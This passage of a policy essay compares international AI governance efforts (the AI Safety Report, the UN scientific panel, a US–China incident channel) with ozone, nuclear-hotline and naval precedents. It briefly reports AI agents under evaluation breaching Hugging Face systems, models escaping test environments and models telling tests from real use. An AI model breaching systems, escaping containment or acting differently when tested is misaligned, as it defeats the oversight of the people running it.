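Governments set the panels' terms of reference and nominate many of their members, but do not edit the reports. Three panels now cover the science, the environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel may have influenced governments most. It advises them on which uses of the chemicals have a workable substitute. Its members include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. These engineers have an interest in the advice, but they also know what a factory can do, and their competitors on the panel can contradict them.

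The system has also handled suspected cheating. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. As with nuclear tests, instruments abroad could detect activity that a government had failed to stop or report. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

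The ozone problem was easier to address than most global risks. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support a phase-out as it developed substitutes. CFCs gave no country a military advantage. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer members' costs. The chemicals also last for decades in the atmosphere, so a review every four years was frequent enough. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it differs from CFCs in nearly every other respect. No rival government would accept a substitute for it, and nobody can detect a model's abilities from abroad.

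### The International AI Safety Report

The idea of a common report on AI risks came out of a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, works at Mila, a Montreal institute whose *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the IPCC as the report's inspiration. The organisers left out the IPCC's most distinctive step, government approval of the text. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, but the panel only gives technical feedback.

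The writing team of the International AI Safety Report has full discretion over its content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it, according to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report makes no policy recommendations. Britain still has a special position, because it commissions the report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat (IISD, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*).

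This design is much faster than the IPCC's. The first edition took about fourteen months from the announcement to publication in January 2025. Planning for the second began in February 2025, and the report came out a year later. The team also published shorter updates in October and November 2025. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article on the chair, mentions an opinion piece in which the people who wrote the October update stressed how fast the field was advancing.

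The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, Britain, India, Japan, France and Germany, and from the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States and Russia are not on the list. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. Backing means little more than naming an expert to comment, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the countries listed.

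The United States took part through its companies rather than its government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft report. China, the other country that matters most for frontier AI, took part through its government, but the list of industry reviewers includes no Chinese developer. Professors at American universities and at Tsinghua University in Beijing also advised on the report. This may be enough to make the report scientifically sound, but an American negotiator cannot present it as something the US government helped to produce, and Chinese companies have had no formal chance to object if it misdescribes their models.

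The best evidence of the report's influence comes from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which summarises an off-the-record discussion at the Brookings Institution. Participants said that the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the report. The remarks are anonymous, and the categories in Chinese law might have come from elsewhere. If the participants are right, regulators in both countries already share some vocabulary, even though Washington refused to back the report.

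### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI falls between the other designs because governments vote on its members but do not approve its reports. The Secretary-General's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were not eligible. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

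The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel on artificial intelligence without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

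The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the debate on the panel. The American delegate called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said was helping to run a large state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. This advice is sound, because governments that cannot edit a report have more reason to ask how its authors settled disputes.

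The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its members wrote it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the evidence. They had little choice, since the mandate already required a non-prescriptive report.

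The UN scientific panel's report on AI avoided recommendations, but its definition of AI still drew political criticism. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the definition makes the people who build AI less visible than earlier OECD and European Union definitions did, apparently in order to be neutral. Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm, but thinks the definition undermines this.

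An incident that summer shows why such wording matters. In September the panel published a short brief on a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, attributes the breach to "AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI". At the Brookings discussion, a participant had attributed it to "OpenAI researchers testing prerelease models". Both descriptions can be accurate, but the second makes it more obvious whom a government should question. The panel did find that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and it criticised current training methods, but a reader who stopped at its description of the event could miss this.

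The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue makes no decisions. Its outputs are summaries by its co-chairs, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains, and the first appeared in September. The areas of agreement were very general, such as that AI holds promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

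A later summary may be more specific. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs have to consult governments beforehand on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the forum's main difficulty is the broad participation that gives it legitimacy, because substantial agreement becomes harder as more countries take part. Participants may also want different things from the forum. In the consultations before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group that put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The mandate provides for no third Dialogue, but the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the process when it reviews its wider digital agreement in 2027.

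### The American position

The US government has objected to the idea of global AI governance more than to any particular scientific finding. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No other country pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In June 2026 a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration still sent an adviser to speak in Geneva a few weeks later.

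This objection seems odd, because the panel can neither regulate nor make recommendations. American officials may fear that an agreed list of risks will become the basis for rules, roughly as happened with ozone. They also need help less than other governments do, since most of the leading AI companies are American. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Without American participation, the UN can still inform other governments, but it cannot give the United States and China, the two main rivals, a common account of the risks. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific matters.

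### No scientific body for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing scientific body. In 2022 its members asked the working group on strengthening the treaty to consider a mechanism for reviewing advances in science and technology. Delegations have argued over whether every member state should have a seat or a small committee should write the reports. Many favour combining a large open meeting with a small committee. The group came close to consensus in December 2024 but has still not reached it, and only its December 2026 session is left.

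A scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention is not very controversial in itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had one since the 1990s, with 25 members who advise the head of the treaty's organisation. But members of the biological treaty decide by consensus, and they have tied the scientific body to harder questions such as verification and aid to poorer members, so a government that dislikes one part of the package can block all of it.

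The AI reports cover a small part of the subject. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An AI report can cover what a model adds to a novice's skill, but it is not meant to track cheaper DNA synthesis or safer laboratory methods. A scientific body for biology could track these developments, and it could start before there is agreement on inspections.

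### Who should control the text, and how often

The American record with the IPCC suggests that line-by-line approval does not keep governments committed to the findings when power changes hands, which weakens the case for it. Line-by-line approval also lets any country delay or weaken the summary, so in a dispute between two rivals, each could veto the most useful sentences. However, a government that had no part in a report can ignore it without consequence, as Washington has done with the second AI Safety Report.

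The ozone panels suggest a better division of labour. Governments decide what to ask, nominate experts and must meet to consider the findings, while the experts control the text. This gives governments a stake in the report without letting them edit it. The two AI assessments also have independent authors, but they are not tied to a treaty whose limits governments must reconsider. The UN panel does have a scheduled meeting with governments, but they are only required to hear its findings.

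Both AI bodies have described the problem of waiting for evidence. Bengio and colleagues call it an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early and may be too late if they wait. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments dealt with the same dilemma by starting with modest limits and setting a date to revise them, which let them act before the science was complete. That would be harder with AI because even modest limits would have to be checked somehow. But governments could begin with something small, such as a common form for reporting incidents, and revise it as evidence comes in.

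Scientists would have to revise a shared assessment of AI far more often than every four years, the ozone panels' schedule. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. According to the UN panel, the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would reach between one and a half and four hours after a year. After four years, even the slower rate would bring it to nearly 60 hours.

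Shorter reports can help assessments keep up with AI. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach came out on 21 September, about two months after the Brookings discussion of the same incident. In two months, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grows by only about 20 to 40 per cent. The panel released the brief as an unedited advance version, which made it available sooner but with some loss of checking. The panel's mandate had allowed for such briefs from the start, so it did not need to ask governments for permission.

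Definitions and categories of risk change slowly, as do lessons about method, such as Bengio and colleagues' warning that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Estimates of what the best models can do, however, go out of date within months. It would make sense to publish these estimates in frequent updates with expiry dates and keep the yearly report for the rest. Faster publication won't reveal what companies keep private, though. Assessors work mainly from published research, and participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how companies manage risks internally.

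## Alert channels for incidents and crises

Governments need alert channels, which are standing lines for warnings and questions, because an official may have to decide overnight whether an intrusion into a power grid is an attack or an accident. Even a scientific brief written in two months would come too late. American and Chinese specialists now worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, report that the affected government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

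### The parts of a channel

Two governments setting up an alert channel must agree on what triggers a message, which is harder than installing the physical line. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, have an unusually precise trigger. Officials who learn of an outbreak ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment.

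Each end of an alert channel needs someone on duty at all hours who knows whom to notify. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had given Russia accurate notice in advance, but it never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

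A first message should state what happened and when, whether it is still going on, whether the sender intended it, and when the next message will come. It can leave out the cause, which may take weeks to find. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a US–China military hotline for AI incidents. According to Baptista and Chen, either government could use it to explain that strange behaviour by one of its AI systems was a mistake, that nobody had ordered it, or that officials were still investigating. In a close precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk nuclear war.

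The receiver has to know that the message comes from the other government. On the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, each side encrypted its messages with random key tapes that its embassy had delivered to the other side. A message that decoded properly almost certainly came from the other government, and neither side had to reveal its more secret codes. Telephone calls are harder to authenticate now that software can imitate a voice.

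An authentic message can still be false, since a government that ordered a cyberattack might call it an accident to gain time. The sender can make an honest message more believable by including information an attacker would withhold, such as the addresses the intruding software is using or how to shut it off. The victim can check this information within minutes, and it helps whatever the sender's motives are.

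Governments also need to agree on how fast a reply is due. It helps to separate an acknowledgement from an answer, because a duty officer can acknowledge a message without deciding anything. When the World Health Organization asks a country about a rumoured outbreak, the country has 24 hours to send either an initial reply or an acknowledgement. Finally, governments should agree on a list of questions each side may ask next. The list would include whether the system is still running, but probably not how the model works, since neither government will discuss that with a rival.

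### Cold War models

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy handed its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave leaders time to think and avoided interpreters' mistakes. The agreement required each government to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require the leader to reply.

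The line proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were flying, because Soviet ships in the area might otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention. But a line between leaders suits only a few crises a decade, and it is used only when a leader judges it necessary.

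The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a much more common danger, the harassment between American and Soviet ships and aircraft that sometimes led to collisions. It banned manoeuvres such as simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and it set common signals. After a collision, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés. This was slow, but the agreement also required a yearly review, at which naval officers went through the incidents one by one, largely out of public view.

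By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but not why it lasted, since relations were very bad again by 1983. The reviews probably helped, because each navy knew it would have to answer to people who understood ships if one of its captains was reckless.

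In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet Defence Ministry. These centres mostly send routine notices about missile launches, inspections and weapons covered by treaties. The notices follow set formats, so staff can translate them quickly, and the steady traffic keeps staff in practice and equipment in working order. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often suggest the centres as a model for AI. Al-Sayed thinks fixed short messages would also make governments work through technical and organisational questions in advance.

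The United States and Russia tried something close to this in 2013, when they agreed to also use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents. In the best-known case, in October 2016, the Obama administration warned Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Because that message was a complaint about deliberate conduct, it was a poor test of whether the line could clear up an accident. The centres' work also depends on treaties. In 2023, Russia stopped sending most of its notices under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, though it said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement.

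### Calls that China did not take

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the two defence ministries since 2008, but neither line has been dependable in an emergency. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call until about a week later.

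On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally, yet for about twelve hours Chinese officials did not return American calls. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, who declined.

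The two sides explain this differently. Carla Freeman, an American scholar of Chinese foreign policy whom Baptista and Chen quote, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers have no authority to say anything in the meantime. In 2001 the diplomats may also have been waiting for the military's version of events.

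In 2023 China's Defence Ministry gave a political reason for not talking, saying that the United States had acted irresponsibly by shooting down what China called a civilian airship and had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation between the militaries. In 2001 Chinese officials said little about the missed calls and stressed American responsibility for the collision. They have also objected more broadly that crisis lines are like a seat belt for a speeding driver. If the United States can fly planes along China's coast with less fear of the consequences, it may do so more often.

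Both explanations fit the facts, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is slow decisions, the governments can authorise duty officers in advance to acknowledge a message and promise a time for the next one. If silence is a deliberate way to express anger or preserve risk, better procedures won't help much. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Chinese generals took General Milley's reassuring calls in 2020 and 2021, and in September 2024 China told the United States that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific. China seems able to use such lines when it has time to prepare and nobody is accusing it of anything.

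The seat-belt objection is also weaker for AI than for surveillance flights. The best-known breaches of 2026 involved American models, so at first China might receive more warnings than it sent.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed to China a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than a week later, the two countries' presidents agreed to set up a channel.

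The official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), specify very little beyond that. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used nearly the same words but kept "AI". The difference may be harmless, but if an ordinary chatbot helped criminals shut down a Chinese port, an American official could argue that the channel did not apply because no super intelligence was involved.

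*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Bessent has given two descriptions that do not quite match. The September proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November he was describing a direct line on which each government would quickly report serious incidents with its own models. The second version leaves out an attack by a third party using a model that someone else built, but it gives each government a clear area of responsibility, which the first does not.

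Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes also noted. The table compares the AI channel with the older models.

| Part | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Risk reduction centres, 1987 | US–China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A leader's judgement | Collisions and other dangerous encounters | Events listed in treaties, plus voluntary notices | "Incidents", undefined |
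| Staff | Operators at all hours | Naval attachés | Duty officers at all hours | Not announced |
| Form of message | Free text | Account of the incident | Set formats | Not announced |
| Authentication | Shared key tapes | Officers known to the other side | Dedicated secure link | Not announced |
| Duty to reply | None, but prompt delivery to the leader | Discussion at the next review | Varies by treaty | None announced |
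| Regular review | None required | Every year | At least once a year | None announced, though the AI dialogue could do it |

Staffing may be harder for Washington than for Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry already handles AI in its arms control department, but Baptista and Chen found no equivalent office in the US government. The Treasury has led for the American side but would be an odd place for a crisis desk. The State Department's risk reduction centre is an obvious candidate because it already has duty officers and secure equipment, though China would have to name a counterpart.

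At the same summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military AI system that broke into a foreign network would fall under both arrangements. Unless each side knows which line to use first, one office may send a warning while the other is still denying the incident.

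Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't need to trust each other to set up such a channel. They only need to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. Sun wants designated contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures, which would at least fill most of the empty cells in the table. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, is more doubtful that the governments will use the channel well than that they can build it.

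The older models also leave out companies. A government knows when it launches a missile, but it may learn that an AI model has escaped its test environment only when the developer reports it. Al-Sayed observes that some of the breaches of 2026 came to light months later, and some only because the companies reported them. American oversight of AI models is mostly voluntary, and Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless AI companies are regulated. That goes too far, since a government could still send warnings about its own military systems and about whatever companies choose to tell it. But company reports can arrive too late for a channel designed to carry warnings within minutes. A California law in force since January 2026, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

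The channel does not appear to be working yet. On 18 November Al-Sayed still described the mechanism as something for the governments to create. The presidents met in Shenzhen the next day. Bessent's account of the meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), stressed an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions and did not mention the incident channel. By early December there was no public sign that either side had opened it, though officials could be testing a line without announcing it. The 1963 hotline went into service ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed the agreement, and by 5 December ten weeks had passed since the September summit. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 agreement already specified the cables and equipment. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

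### Where to set the threshold

Officials have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, usually before the facts are clear. Suppose one country has 200 events a year that might deserve an alert, such as a model behaving strangely on a network or an unexplained intrusion, and only four are serious. Its officials send alerts for 90 per cent of the serious events and 5 per cent of the other 196. In an average year they will send 3.6 real alerts and 9.8 false ones, so only about 27 per cent of their alerts will be real.

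This is a poor result for officials who are right about 95 per cent of the time. Serious events are so rare that the small share of harmless events the officials misjudge still outnumbers the dangerous events they correctly identify. The next table shows what happens if the officials become stricter or looser. The rates are invented, but any threshold forces a similar trade-off.

| Threshold | Serious events recognised | False-alarm rate | Alerts a year | Share that are real | Serious events missed a year | Chance that the first five alerts are all false |
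|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 70% | 1% | About 5 | 59% | 1.2 | 1% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | About 13 | 27% | 0.4 | 21% |
| Looser | 98% | 20% | About 43 | 9% | 0.08 | 62% |

With the looser threshold, the receiving government gets an alert every eight or nine days, and ten out of eleven are false. Its duty officers will soon stop waking anyone, and some of their superiors may suspect that the sender is trying to wear them down or to hide a real attack among the false alarms. The stricter threshold makes each alert worth reading, but more than one serious event a year then passes without a warning. If the receiving government learns of such an event from its own intelligence services, it will probably assume concealment, even if the sender made an honest mistake. Trust in the sender's honesty is harder to restore than trust in its competence, which too many false alarms would damage.

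The governments can ease the trade-off with two levels of message. All 13 alerts would go to the duty desk as preliminary notices, which require only an acknowledgement. The sender would then investigate for a few hours and upgrade the notices that still looked serious. If this second check removed 80 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of the real ones, leaders would see about five alerts a year, and 64 per cent of them would be real. That is slightly better than the strict threshold achieves, and the other side would have had early notice of nine serious events in ten. The drawback is that an AI system could do a lot of damage in those few hours, so an event that touched nuclear command systems would have to skip the first level.

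In practice, the officials would not see all 200 events. If companies reported only half of them, 27 per cent of alerts would still be real, but the country would fail to warn of more than half of its serious incidents. It could not correct for this by changing the alert threshold.

False alarms can also begin inside one government. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on CNN reporting, the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. An incident channel would have been of limited use. The Americans did not know at first that the report was wrong, so they had no incident to report, and a Chinese denial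 would have sounded the same whether or not it was true. The channel could have helped only later, if the ships had met and Washington had found the error in time to explain it.

Nobody can choose the right alert threshold for AI incidents in advance, because nobody knows how many incidents there will be. The people who staff the channel could adjust it through yearly reviews like the naval ones, going through every alert and every incident that should have led to one, and counting how many alerts were real. The reviews would work best if the same officers came back each year, since they would remember which explanations had turned out to be true.

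## The US–China talks on AI, on three tracks

The incident channel came out of wider talks between Americans and Chinese about AI. Scholars and former officials have held such talks since at least 2019, and the two governments since 2024. In 2026 all three tracks were active and addressed a danger that both governments acknowledge, even as the governments quarrelled over chips and the copying of AI models. To test the multi-track proposal, however, the talks also need agreed links between the tracks, and these are much harder to find than the meetings themselves.

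### Track 2: a private dialogue and public statements

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two groups. In 2020, Allen and Fu published a joint essay on which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI.

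The dialogue has since outlasted two changes of American president and long periods without official talks on AI. Two private institutions kept it going without the mandate that advocates of formality expect to provide such continuity. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, has taken part for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview from last summer, he discussed the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. Apart from the essay and the shared glossary of AI terms, the institutions have published little that would let outsiders judge the results.

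The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more public. Leading AI scientists from China, the West and elsewhere first met in England in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and they publish a statement after each meeting. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio among the main signatories. Bengio is Canadian, so the dialogues are not strictly bilateral.

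The scientists' proposals are unusually specific. In 2023 they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define "red lines", and to be able to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers would have to show regulators that a very advanced model would not cross these lines before releasing it. Participants at the Beijing meeting of March 2024 suggested some of these lines, such as that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

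Neither government has shown any sign of adopting the spending target. Two other ideas have made more progress, at least on paper. The Venice statement of September 2024 called for national AI safety authorities to cooperate on incident reporting, and two years later the American and Chinese presidents agreed on an incident channel. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expects the new official dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models before release.

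These similarities are weak evidence that officials took ideas from the scientists' statements, because many other people were making the same proposals. For instance, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for some form of incident reporting or alert system in September 2026. In 2024, a Chinese national standards committee had told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. No official on either side has publicly credited the scientists' statements.

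Wasil and Durgin found that prominent experts in both countries worry about AI escaping human control. But they searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common the worry is.

Smaller Track 2 meetings have multiplied. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, told NPR of several "very substantive" discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Sacks sensed that participants felt a shared vulnerability. Jack Shanahan, the retired American general, has noticed Chinese participants becoming more willing to talk, even though they think their country is behind in some areas.

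These impressions come from people who chose to attend, and their counterparts may be unusually worried too. According to NPR, American officials tend to focus on cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, while Chinese officials focus on the stability of their regime and on making their own hardware. When American AI companies called in September for a global agreement to slow the most advanced work, the idea was poorly received in China.

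### Track 1.5: officials from one side

The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, a month before Xi visited Washington. The series began in 2023. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists participants from Chinese government departments, local governments and think tanks. The American participants came from organisations including the Asia Society, a nonprofit based in New York.

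The newspaper mentions no serving American officials. If none attended, this was Track 1.5 for the Chinese and Track 2 for the Americans. Chinese officials could ask American experts questions directly, while American officials had to rely on what the experts told them afterwards.

AI also shared the agenda with political trust, trade, and science and technology. Chinese state television reported that earlier sessions had produced "concrete proposals", but the newspaper gives no example. A dialogue that meets about once a year on so many subjects may help maintain contacts, but it can hardly work through a question such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The track meant to connect officials with experts therefore seems the weakest of the three.

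### Track 1: from Geneva to Shenzhen

The official talks have produced no joint document devoted to AI. Each government normally issues its own account of a meeting, and an agreement is easier to rely on when it appears in both accounts.

| Meeting | AI in the American account | AI in the Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A candid exchange on AI risks; concern about China's misuse of AI | A constructive exchange; objections to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
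| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans to be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Coordination on AI safety and human control of AI; nothing specifically military |

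The Geneva meeting, the first between the two governments devoted to AI, followed from a promise that Presidents Biden and Xi had made in California in November 2023. The delegations agreed on nothing specific and set no date for another round. None followed while Biden was in office. At their last meeting, in Lima later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

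President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the main political result was that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that AI received little attention.

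Experts disagreed about what this meant for AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) argued that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* called the new joint bodies on trade and investment "a management device" that appeared to exclude AI and other hard subjects. The Council's reading fitted the published results better in May, but by September Fudan's looked better because the two governments had begun to discuss AI in the same talks as trade.

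Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that they discussed a channel for AI concerns. The exchange was part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

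Diplomats and White House staff had already met in Geneva in 2024, so the 2026 talks were the first only if the ministry meant the first in this format. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), more accurately described a plan to "restart" talks on AI safety. In 2026 economic officials led the talks instead. They may have read the Geneva files, but nothing in their public statements suggests that they were continuing from where Geneva had stopped, which a standing process would have made much easier.

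At the Washington summit, the presidents agreed on a dialogue about the "risks and benefits" of AI. The texts ChinaTechNews quotes put the "next exchange" in November, so both governments apparently counted the New York talks as the first. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the presidents wanted to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and prevent the misuse of AI.

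According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The new name was the easiest of the announced results to carry out, but China kept writing "AI" and seems to have either ignored the change or never agreed to it.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

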